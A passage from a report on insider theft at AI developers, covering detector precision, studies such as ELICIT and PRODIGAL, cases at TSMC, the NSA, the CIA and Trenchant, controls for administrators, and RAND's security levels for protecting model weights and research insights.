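A developer might monitor only the 50 people with access to its weights. This cuts the number of alarms fortyfold, to about one every two years, so the developer can investigate each one thoroughly. But if thieves are as common among the 50 as among all staff, precision stays the same, because true and false alarms fall by the same proportion. Precision would rise only if thieves were more common in this group, perhaps because foreign agencies try to recruit its members. If thieves were ten times as common in the group as among all staff, precision would be 48%.

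Timing can concentrate the search further. Suppose that half of all thefts fall in a 30-day window around resignation, roughly as in the Carnegie Mellon cases, and that 10% of staff leave each year. The window then holds

10% × 30 / 365 ≈ 0.8%

of all person-days (one person-day is one employee on one day). With half of the thefts in 0.8% of the time, theft is about 60 times as concentrated there as on average.

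In the 2,000-person company, 200 people leave each year and one of the two thieves is among them. If the company reviews each leaver once, and the review flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest leavers, it can expect 0.9 true alarms and two false ones, a precision of 31%.

But honest leavers also behave unusually, such as by copying family photos, clearing out folders and opening old documents to write handover notes. If the review flagged 5% of them, it would raise ten false alarms and precision would return to 8%. The review also can't catch a thief who stays, and the known cases may overstate how many thefts happen near resignation.

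Requiring a second warning sign helps if the two signs are independent. If each appears in 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff, both appear in 81% of thieves but only one honest person in 10,000, so about 89% of the people flagged would be thieves. But real signs often occur together. For example, an engineer finishing a project may download many files and work at night. If 30% of the honest people with the first sign also had the second, only 21% of those flagged would be thieves.

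### ELICIT on a company network

Researchers seldom get to test a detector on a real company's records. Maloof and Stephens (2007, *elicit*) describe one such test, of a MITRE system called ELICIT. They recorded traffic on a large company's internal network for 284 days and extracted more than 91 million events generated by over 3,900 users.

ELICIT had 76 detectors. One raised an alarm if someone searched for any of 13 sensitive terms, such as "proprietary". Another flagged people who printed to a different floor, as a thief might do to keep documents away from colleagues. About 95% of documents went to a printer on the user's own floor. Some detectors compared how many documents someone browsed in 15 minutes with their own history, and others counted files taken from people outside their department, projects and email contacts. ELICIT combined the alarms into a score from 0 to 1, using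 experts' estimates of how likely thieves and honest staff were to do each thing.

A red team (people playing the attacker) then staged thefts modelled on real cases. The developers knew nothing about these scenarios until after the test. Six staged thefts over 19 days gave usable results. ELICIT flagged the thief on 16 of those days. It also flagged an average of 23 of the 1,548 innocent people active each day, a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

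The 23 false alarms a day add up to about 1,000 over the roughly 45 working days in the test months, compared with 16 true alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms were true. The test months also included six thefts, far more than a company of this size should expect in that time.

The ranking was much better than that figure suggests. On 15 of the 19 days, the thief had the highest or second-highest score in the company. An analyst who looked only at the top two people each day would have caught him on those days, with at most two false alarms a day. That cutoff was not set before the test, so the result may overstate how well the system works, but it suggests that analysts should work down a ranked list until they run out of time. Maloof and Stephens report that analysts could quickly clear false alarms when they could see the person's history and job alongside the score.

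Administrative staff made up 10% of users and accounted for 39% of false alarms, probably because their work takes them into many departments' files. To reduce these false alarms, a company could compare administrative staff only with one another.

The failures are more worrying for an AI developer. ELICIT missed the one theft of software, ranking the thief 149th on the first day and 238th on the second. Its detectors focused on documents, and none covered the server that held the software. Two other staged thefts left no usable data because a misconfiguration routed the thief's traffic around the sensors. Maloof and Stephens excluded both, which is fair in a test of the detectors, but a real company would have missed them. ELICIT therefore flagged five of the six thefts that left usable data, and five of all eight.

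It was also built to find people who look at things outside their duties. Most of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases stole from their own area of work, where this approach is weakest.

### PRODIGAL and the top of the list

In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested a larger system, PRODIGAL, for the US defence research agency DARPA. Software on the workstations of about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation recorded some 5.5 million actions a day, including logins, emails, file access and printing. A red team led by CERT added traces of invented thefts to real users' records. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

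In the main scenario, three insiders conspired over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a company. In September 2012, the red team's traces covered 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The table compares two of the detectors by how many of these user-days each ranked near the top of the month's list.

| Detector | AUC | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
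|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Detector for theft led by one person | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

Detectors are often rated by AUC, the area under their performance curve. It is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen guilty user-day above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The general detector had a clearly higher AUC, but an analyst with time for 50 cases a month would have found only two real cases with it and nine with the other detector.

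The reason is again that theft is rare. This organisation has about 120,000 user-days in a month. With an AUC of 0.97, an average of 3% of honest user-days rank above a guilty one, so an investigator working down the list would review about 3,600 innocent user-days before reaching it. Since nobody will look at the 5,000th result, a company buying a detector should ask how many real cases appear in the first 50.

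The second detector did well because it looked for CERT's "Ambitious Leader" pattern. It ignored 33 of the 98 guilty user-days because they didn't fit. CERT also led the red team that inserted the thefts, so the detector was probably better suited to them than to a real theft. In October, the detector placed six of 44 guilty user-days in the top 50.

The researchers ran 484 experiments over the two months, and some methods did no better than chance. A company wouldn't know in advance which method would work against a particular thief. Senator and colleagues conclude that a working system has to combine several methods, and say PRODIGAL is not yet ready for deployment. They also treated all the real staff as honest. That is reasonable because theft is so rare, but the study would have counted any real thief the software caught as a false alarm.

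A follow-up, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, ran a combination of detectors over 16 months of real records with scripted cases inserted. It reports that the detectors could find a large variety of scenarios without advance information about which were present or when they occurred. Sixteen months of records provide better evidence than two, but the thefts were still scripted.

### Volunteers who played thieves

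Inserted cases can show only what their designers think a thief would do. To study how people behave when they have a reason to steal, Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, recruited 61 MITRE employees and randomly gave each an honest or a malicious role. Both groups had to imagine that they were short of money and gather information on a topic. In the scenario, the honest group was trying to win a promotion, while the malicious group had accepted a better-paid job that required inside information about a sensitive contract.

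Participants had up to ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop. They thought they were testing software against keystroke logging, and the person running the sessions didn't know the real purpose either. This kept both from biasing the result.

The malicious group handed over 375 megabytes on average, compared with 69 for the honest group. The malicious participants ran more searches and tended to keep whole documents, an approach Caputo and colleagues call "grab and go", while the honest participants spent time selecting and organising what they found. The malicious participants also split the task into more sessions and sometimes opened stored copies of pages instead of the originals, apparently to avoid the monitoring.

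Random assignment makes this good evidence that the role caused the difference, but the difference might not identify a thief at work. The two groups could overlap a lot even though their averages differ, and a few people with huge downloads could account for much of the gap. Participants also used the laptop only for the task, so the thieves' searches weren't mixed with a week of ordinary work. At an AI developer, where an engineer may move hundreds of gigabytes in a morning, 375 megabytes would not stand out.

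MITRE's 2024 role-playing study found that anomaly detection and data-loss-prevention software were not helpful for detecting insider risk. It favoured particular combinations of signs in how people search for, collect and remove information, and found no major differences between remote and office workers. The finding on anomaly detection conflicts with PRODIGAL's results, but only somewhat, because PRODIGAL's general detector also would have shown an analyst very few of the guilty user-days.

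### Scores on made-up companies

Most researchers have no access to real company records, so they test detectors on a dataset that CERT created. It contains the emails, logins, file access, web visits and device use of invented employees, a few of whom are thieves. Detectors often score very well on it, but those scores are weak evidence of how well they would work at a real workplace.

*Chimera* (2025) points out that the honest behaviour in simulated datasets is as artificial as the malicious behaviour. A detector can then succeed by learning the difference between the programs that generated the two. Real offices have administrators who open everyone's files and engineers who back up a laptop at midnight. If the simulation leaves such people out, the most important number, the false-positive rate, will look too low. In the earlier example, the precision of a detector that flags 0.1% of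 simulated staff but 1% of real staff would fall from 47% to 8%.

The dataset is also old and fixed. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) lists what the dataset lacks, including manipulation of colleagues, thefts prepared in several stages, and the chat threads and code-review notes that modern offices produce. Its records aren't guaranteed to agree, so an email and a file log may describe events that couldn't both have happened. Because the dataset doesn't change, researchers can keep adjusting their methods until they fit its particular thieves.

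Accuracy can be a misleading measure when few staff steal. If two people in 2,000 steal, a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 99.9% of staff correctly but misses both thieves. If a paper reports only accuracy, its detector may be no better.

Both papers respond with better simulations. *Chimera* uses language models to play the staff of a company, and *OrgForge-IT* generates new data with different company sizes and threats. These should be harder to game, but a detector that does well in a simulation may still do poorly in a real workplace. To find out, researchers would have to run detectors that score well on CERT's data, without changing them, on real records with inserted thefts, like those used in the PRODIGAL trial.

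### The polygraph and the same arithmetic

The problem of rare thieves applies equally to screening people by background check or lie detector. The US National Academies argued this in their 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. A polygraph records signs such as breathing, pulse and sweating while someone answers questions, and several US agencies use it on staff with access to secrets.

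The report describes a hypothetical polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, given to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. This index is the same measure as AUC, so the test is about as good as ELICIT, which scored 0.92. The examiner can set the test to flag more or fewer people.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Honest staff who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | About 1,600 | 0.5% |
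| Lenient | 2 of 10 | About 40 | 5% |

The first setting puts about 200 honest people under suspicion for each spy it finds, and the second misses most of the spies. The report concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

The one real advantage of monitoring over the polygraph is that an analyst can check what caused the alarm. If an engineer copied a large file because her team was moving to a new data centre, the analyst can confirm this by looking at the plan for the move and asking her colleagues. Someone who fails a polygraph because he was nervous has no similar way to clear himself.

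### Decoys

A decoy file lowers the false-positive rate because nobody has a work reason to open it. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of thieves open a decoy during the year and one in 2,000 honest employees does so by accident. The 2,000-person company can then expect one true alarm and one false one. The decoy's precision is 50%, six times that of the original monitoring, even though it misses half the thieves.

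Rippling, which sells payroll and personnel software, says it caught a spy by setting a trap. In March 2025 it sued its rival Deel, alleging that Deel had paid a Rippling employee, Keith O'Brien, to pass on confidential information. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reports that O'Brien was a payroll compliance manager in Dublin and that Rippling set the trap to confirm its suspicions. According to Blasting News' *Rippling contro Deel* (2026), Rippling created a fake channel called #d-defectors on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and sent a legal letter to Deel's leaders. Court papers allege that the supposed spy looked for the channel straight away.

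If Deel's leaders had reason to know of the channel and nobody at Rippling did, such a search is hard to explain as ordinary curiosity. An access log can show that an employee opened a file, but the trap could also show that someone outside the company told him to look for it, which a log cannot.

O'Brien later said in an affidavit that Deel paid him for the information (Fortune, 2025). Deel denies Rippling's claims. It acknowledges a payment of about $6,000 but says the money was for living expenses (Calcalist, *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations*). It also alleges that O'Brien was a whistleblower and that Rippling pressured him to tell a false story, which Rippling denies. The allegations remain unproven, but *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in September 2026 to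 block O'Brien's testimony and let Rippling's trade-secret claims proceed.

Even by Rippling's account, the company already suspected a leak to a particular rival and designed the decoy for that rival, so the decoy did not pick out a thief from thousands of staff on its own. As the dispute over O'Brien's motives also shows, a decoy can reveal that someone looked for something but not why, since a whistleblower and a spy might both do so.

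Decoy files would probably help an AI developer most against people exploring its systems, such as an outsider using a stolen login or an employee from an unrelated team. An engineer who already works with the real weights has no reason to open a fake copy. Backup and search programs also open files, so the developer would have to exclude them from the alerts to avoid false alarms every night.

### Theft at TSMC

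TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is known for strict security but still lost secrets over a long period. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison. He had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment. According to the Associated Press's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026), the court found that he used his relationships with former colleagues to get TSMC's secrets, which he photographed, copied and passed along to help his new employer win business. Tokyo Electron says neither the court nor its own investigation found that the company had organised the theft.

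TSMC detected the leak itself. Kommersant's *Суд Тайваня вынес приговоры по делу о выдаче Tokyo Electron наработок TSMC* reports that the company went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, after an internal investigation found irregularities. But according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft*, the ruling dates Chen's thefts from 2023 to 2025, so at least 18 months passed between the first theft and TSMC's report to the authorities. Three of the engineers who helped him also received prison sentences, of two, three and six years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two former TSMC employees in July 2026.

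The method of theft helps explain the delay. Chen had left, so TSMC could no longer monitor him, and the people it could monitor were trusted engineers. Photographing a screen creates no upload, email or print job, so the logs would show only that someone opened a document, which engineers do all day. A few pictures could capture an AI developer's training method in the same way.

In a separate case, prosecutors in July 2026 charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for China. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). If the charge is true, a detector for unusually large downloads would probably have missed the copying, because a manager could easily open 21 documents in a normal day's work.

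## Do the controls hold against the people who run the systems?

Controls against theft are weakest against the people who run them. System administrators, infrastructure engineers and security staff can often change or switch off the controls that restrain everyone else. In three well-documented thefts, from the NSA, the CIA and the hacking-tool developer Trenchant, insiders took advantage of controls that were missing, incomplete or entrusted to the wrong people. These cases are better evidence of how controls fail when an organisation applies them badly than of how well they work when it applies them in full.

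### Why administrators are a separate problem

Unlike ordinary employees, administrators may operate the controls that are meant to keep them out of files they have no right to open. They can grant access to themselves or others, and they may be able to read or alter the logs that would record it. They also know which systems the company watches closely.

Administrators' normal work can look suspicious. They copy large amounts of data to make backups, log in at night to repair faults and open systems that belong to other teams. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour will flag them constantly, and if analysts adjust it to ignore them, it may miss a real theft.

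Security staff can also find out whom the organisation suspects. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI's counterintelligence service, searched the bureau's database for his name to check whether he was under investigation.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, by the Defense Department's count. In June 2013 the NSA began Secure the Net, a reform programme that came to 40 measures. Congress later asked for an independent audit, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven measures on privileged access.

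| Reform on paper | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Set up tiers of administrator rights | Done |
| Count administrators and remove rights they don't need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully done |
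| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done; the number rose |

A year before the audit, the NSA had told two congressional committees that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The auditors found that it had reported some as complete after only partial progress.

The agency's best-known reform was a two-person rule for administrators. The version the auditors checked governed access to server rooms. Such a rule makes it harder to tamper with a machine unseen, but it doesn't require a second person to approve what an administrator does over the network. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

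The plan to reduce the number of privileged users failed partly because the NSA didn't know how many it had. It had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet it no longer had. The agency sensibly withdrew some users' rights and made them reapply with a reason, but it then reported the new total as a reduction without reliable evidence of the old one, and the total kept growing. Its list of people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials later counted the requests for this permission, found fewer than their unsupported estimate, and declared the measure complete. Government Executive (2017), which covered the audit when a redacted version was released, reports that the agency lacked a strategy and a detailed plan for the reforms.

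The NSA called its progress a "good news story" and said it had moved fast because the risk was urgent. The Department of Defense Inspector General accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk. The auditors picked the seven measures that seemed to matter most rather than a random sample, so the other 33 may have gone better. They checked whether the NSA had carried out its reforms but did not measure whether the reforms prevented thefts.

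### The CIA's development network

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them a year earlier from the network where the agency's developers wrote such software. Federal authorities named a former employee, Joshua Schulte, as the suspect in 2018. TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* reports that his first jury could not agree on the most serious charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022.

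Unlike the NSA, the CIA had followed its own rules. The network had passed its security review and met every requirement then in force, but those requirements didn't include monitoring what users did. Users shared administrator passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable media, and anyone on the network could reach old data indefinitely. The CIA had stronger safeguards on its main office network. It gave that network's privileged users frequent security reviews and training, but left out the tool developers, despite their extraordinary access.

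An AI developer could easily have the same gap. Its office systems may have good logs and strict access rules, while researchers run their own computing clusters with whatever settings let them work fastest.

The task force couldn't establish what the thief had taken because it lacked adequate records. It estimated the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A one-terabyte set of model weights falls within that range. The task force also admitted that the CIA might still not have known about the loss if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

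The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the Gold folder, which held the final versions of the tools. Gold was better protected, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older material even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. This is useful evidence because the same thief faced better-protected and less protected folders on the same network. But the task force relied partly on what WikiLeaks had not published, and nobody can tell how much of any difference in outcome came from the protection rather than the size.

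Only redacted excerpts of the report are public. Senator Ron Wyden obtained them from the Justice Department after they were used as evidence in a court case, according to his *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### The manager who oversaw the inquiry

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. It kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. Peter Williams, a senior manager who had once worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, used his access to that network to steal at least eight components between 2022 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

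The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price of the stolen tools at up to $4 million and the company's loss at $35 million. The loss figure is less reliable than it looks because, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), it comes from Williams's own estimate, which covered at least two of the eight tools. He had received at least $1.3 million of what his contracts promised.

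The first warning came from the FBI, which told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its tools, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Williams became general manager that month, and Trenchant had him oversee the employee who investigated the leak. The inquiry found no intrusion into the secure network, only that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Prosecutors say the inquiry wrongly blamed one of Williams's subordinates, TechNadu reports.

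The FBI meanwhile ran its own investigation and interviewed Trenchant's staff. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams signed a contract for another tool, worth $500,000, in June 2025, shortly before one of his interviews. He told agents how he thought someone could have taken the code. When they later confronted him with evidence, he admitted he had taken it the way he had described.

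About two and a half years passed between his first sale and the FBI's warning. The isolated network may have kept outsiders away, but it couldn't stop someone with permission to use it. Under the deterrence model, he may have kept going because he thought he was very unlikely to be caught while he was overseeing the company's inquiry.

### Assuming that colleagues are safe

Trenchant's choice of overseer was an extreme form of a common mistake. Bunn and Sagan collected security failures from nuclear sites, armies, banks and other guarded organisations, and found that managers often trust people because they like them or selected them carefully. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials reorganised her security to stop an attack from outside. Two of her bodyguards, one of them her personal favourite, then killed her.

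According to Bunn and Sagan, organisations that consider their staff an elite are especially prone to this mistake because they stress loyalty to keep morale high. An AI developer that rejects most applicants could make it too, even though a hard technical interview tests skill, not honesty.

Hiring more security staff isn't a complete answer, because somebody has to watch them too. In one database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. They may have more opportunity than other employees, so the figure doesn't show that they are less honest.

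A rule that two people must act together can also fail. In 2004, thieves targeted a bank vault in Northern Ireland that took two managers to open. They held both managers' families hostage and got away with £26 million. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but he was acquitted.) Several insiders worked together in about 10% of the crimes in the same database. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

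Security tests can mislead if the people being tested help to run them. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, the company that supplied the guards learned the details of mock attacks and told its officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings to defend. The guards scored "outstanding" for years. A developer that stages a theft to test its controls should therefore keep the plan from the administrators who operate those controls.

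Bunn and Sagan chose their cases to illustrate mistakes, so their guide can't show how often a mistake leads to a theft. Its lessons about trust should apply to AI developers better than its lessons about equipment, because a radiation detector at the exit can detect nuclear material but not a copied file.

### Controls designed for administrators

Eight years before Snowden's leak became public, *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended dividing duties, enforcing least privilege, logging activity and taking extra care with privileged users such as administrators. Five controls put this advice into practice. Matching them to the three cases relies on hindsight, and a thief blocked by one control might have found another way.

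**No permanent administrator rights.** Administrators' rights can expire after each task, like the other access described earlier. This would have given the NSA an exact list of its privileged users and shortened it whenever someone no longer needed the rights. At the CIA, individual rights could have replaced the shared passwords, which make it hard to tell from a log who did what. At Trenchant, expiry might have ended Williams's access to the code when he became general manager, if that job didn't require it, but by then he had been stealing for more than two years.

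**Reviewed changes.** An administrator proposes a change to a system's settings, a colleague approves it, and software applies it, so nobody alters the live system directly. This makes it much harder for one administrator to give himself access or turn off a log. It would have helped most at the NSA, where the auditors wanted approvers to follow consistent processes when granting privileged access or permission to move data. It would have done little to prevent the copying at Trenchant, because someone who already has permission to open a file doesn't need to change any settings to copy it.

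**A separate team keeps and reads the logs.** Each machine sends its records straight to a system that its own administrators can't alter. The CIA's task force thought that monitoring and a proper audit system could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. Good logs would at least have narrowed the estimate of how much was stolen, which ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. At the NSA, such logs would have covered the privileged users whom its software didn't monitor. People who can edit the logs shouldn't have access to the files that the logs protect.

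**Secrets held in hardware.** Some chips can use a cryptographic key without revealing it. An administrator can use such a chip to prove his identity or decrypt a file, but he can't copy the key and share it as he could a password. Giving each person their own key of this kind would have addressed the CIA's shared passwords and the gaps in the NSA's login checks, but it would not have protected the hacking tools from developers who had to read and edit the code.

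This control suits model weights better than source code, because people rarely need to read the weights. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and set up the hardware to release the key only to approved machines running approved software. An administrator who copied the encrypted file would then be unable to use it. He could still try to get a harmful change into the approved software, so the developer would also need to review changes to it.

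Duties should be divided so that no one who can reach an asset also grants access to it, keeps its logs or investigates its loss. This is the control Trenchant most clearly lacked. Investigators who reported to the parent company, without involving the unit's managers, could have treated Williams as one of the people with access to the stolen code.

Dividing duties makes theft less likely to succeed. If three controls each independently stopped 70% of thefts (an invented figure), a thief who had to get past all three would succeed 0.3³ of the time, or about 3%.

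| Controls that the thief can switch off | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 9% |
| Two | 30% |
| All three | 100% |

If one administrator runs all three controls, adding a fourth that he also runs gives the organisation no further protection against him. Moving one of the existing three to someone else would help more. This is hard for a small company, because three infrastructure engineers can't split the work many ways and still cover for one another's holidays.

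Dividing duties can also leave gaps between teams. The CIA found that no single officer had the power to ensure that all its systems were secure, so nobody was accountable for the one the tools were taken from. Poor communication between its security, personnel, medical and counterintelligence offices had also sometimes kept it from connecting warning signs. An AI developer therefore needs one person who is responsible for all the controls but can't open the weights or edit the logs.

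### What is different about AI researchers

Administrators need power over systems but seldom need to understand what is stored on them. AI researchers may have no administrator rights, but they know which results matter and why. Four features of their work limit what controls can do.

Researchers need broad access because they often can't say in advance which old experiment or part of the code will turn out to be relevant. Requiring a reason for each file therefore suits their work poorly. The CIA's tool developers had similar freedom, and the task force blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. It recommended separating the people, knowledge and tools, and strictly enforcing need-to-know access.

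The people who run these systems change employers often, usually without dishonest intent. A developer can close a departing employee's account on her last day, but it can't remove what she has learned. Many of the jobs open to her are at direct rivals, so even in an ordinary job change she may take that knowledge to the company that could use it best.

They can also rebuild methods from memory, which controls on files can't prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a figure that indicates what such knowledge may be worth. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, one year of improvements is worth

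2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

times as much computing power. No single person carries a year of the whole field's progress in her head, and researchers have published much of it, so this is a ceiling on what one leaver could give a rival. Even a small part of it could be valuable to a company that spends billions on computers.

Finally, skilled researchers are hard to replace, which can make managers reluctant to enforce the rules against them. Bunn and Sagan describe an extreme example from the US Army. Nidal Hasan, a military psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had openly defended suicide bombers for years. Nobody began proceedings to remove him, partly because the process was cumbersome and partly because the army wanted to keep someone with his specialty. A manager whose project depends on one engineer has a similar reason to overlook it when that engineer breaks a rule about copying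 data.

### Do strict controls drive researchers away?

Developers have reason to worry that strict security will drive staff away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include isolated premises, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication in their two highest security levels for insights. They expect such measures to change how an organisation works. They also expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because protecting what people know means restricting their conversations and daily work.

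That only partly supports the claim, because it is expert judgement about productivity, and people may tolerate slower work without quitting. The study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, in which heavy monitoring made a company seem less ethical to job candidates, is more relevant, but it measured opinions, not resignations. Trenchant's staff worked with code on an isolated network, so some highly skilled programmers do accept strict conditions. But they knew about those conditions when they took the job, and a researcher who joined an open laboratory may react differently when it imposes similar ones.

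Whether security drives people away also depends on how strict the controls are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two lowest security levels impose a minimal burden, and that a company could probably reach the third, which adds an insider-threat programme and divided networks, while still looking like an ordinary company. A travel ban may drive people away even if logging does not.

The five controls for administrators should cause less trouble than limits on research, because they mainly affect the infrastructure and security teams. A researcher who runs experiments through an approved program may not notice that administrators' rights now expire, or that another team keeps the logs. A developer could therefore adopt most of these controls before settling the harder question of how freely researchers should share ideas.

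If a control does affect researchers, its cost should include the resignations it causes. If replacing one researcher costs $3 million, again an invented figure, losing one every six or seven years would use up the entire $450,000 a year that the developer in the earlier example could justify spending on a control to protect its own profits. Preventing harm to third parties justified spending $100 million a year. By that measure, the control would still be worth having if it drove away 30 researchers a year, provided that the estimate of harm was sound.

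Each resignation is also a security risk, because a researcher who leaves in frustration may take her knowledge of methods to a rival. A control that protects the weights could therefore increase the loss of insights. This is a reason to apply the strictest rules to the weights, which few people need to copy, and to be more cautious about restricting conversation.

A developer can also reduce the burden by dropping rules that achieve nothing. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless, ineffective or harmful. This is a rough guess, but they make a convincing case that senseless rules lead people to stop taking sensible ones seriously. They also argue that fair treatment and a complaints process that gets results are fairly cheap ways to reduce resentment. A researcher who can get a bad rule changed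 has less reason to work around it or leave.

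## What do AI developers apply to model weights, and who checks it?

AI developers protect model weights with several of the controls described so far, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. RAND has described what more they would need to do to stop stronger attackers, and rules in California and the EU require them to disclose some of what they do. None of this shows how well a developer's controls would protect the weights from its own staff, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

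### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 framework sorts attacks into levels by the people, time and money behind them, then lists measures that should stop attacks at each level. The measures are cumulative, so a developer at level 3 also applies everything in levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Some of what it adds against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Access only for relevant groups of staff; a log of who opened the weights |
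| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; records that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Background checks for all staff; new screening every six months for those with access to the weights |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Vetting like that of US nuclear weapons staff; a 24-hour wait before changes to the software that controls access |
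| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Nobody works on the system alone; personal protection for staff |

RAND first counts insiders as attackers at level 3, and it describes them as one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. A developer at level 2 has some measures that would hinder a dishonest employee, but it has no good grounds to claim that its weights are safe from staff.

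RAND's level 3 covers insiders with few resources of their own. RAND groups them with crime gangs because a robust defence against either costs about the same. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service has far more help, so stopping that engineer would probably take level 4 or 5.

Level 3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more, and for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Level 4 needs four layers and level 5 needs eight. Extra layers add little protection if one administrator can switch off several of them, so the developer also has to divide control of them.

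RAND considers level 5 impossible for now. It would require keeping the weights, apart from the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection, and letting at most 50 gigabytes a month leave that network by any route. Removing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 20 months.

### Bribery, threats and planted employees

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to help steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to an armed break-in. Five of them work through people. Experts estimated the chance that a single operation using each vector would succeed against an average technology company at level 1. The next table shows three of the five.

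| Method | Crime gang or similar | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | Top-priority operation by a top state agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or willing cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Planting a job candidate | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Success here means real progress towards the weights, though other barriers may remain. If the estimates are right, most attackers would do better to bribe or threaten an existing employee than to plant a new one. Screening applicants would then address the smaller part of the insider threat from all attackers except the most capable states.

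A low score is also weaker reassurance than it seems. RAND generally assigns a defence to the lowest level at which attackers have more than a 20% chance of success with the method. An attacker with exactly a 20% chance who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the risk, so a developer that expects many attempts should not ignore a method just because it has the lowest score.

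### Why insights are harder to protect

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors and another five levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker. Six of the vectors are new, including drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and getting information from former employees. These three wouldn't be much use for stealing terabytes of weights, but any of them could be enough to steal a short method.

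A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but it has to protect research insights in many more, because researchers need them on their own computers, in documents and in conversation. AI tools can add to the problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might reveal a restricted method to an engineer without permission to see it.

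Their experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, including honest employees who reveal too much at a conference or a party.

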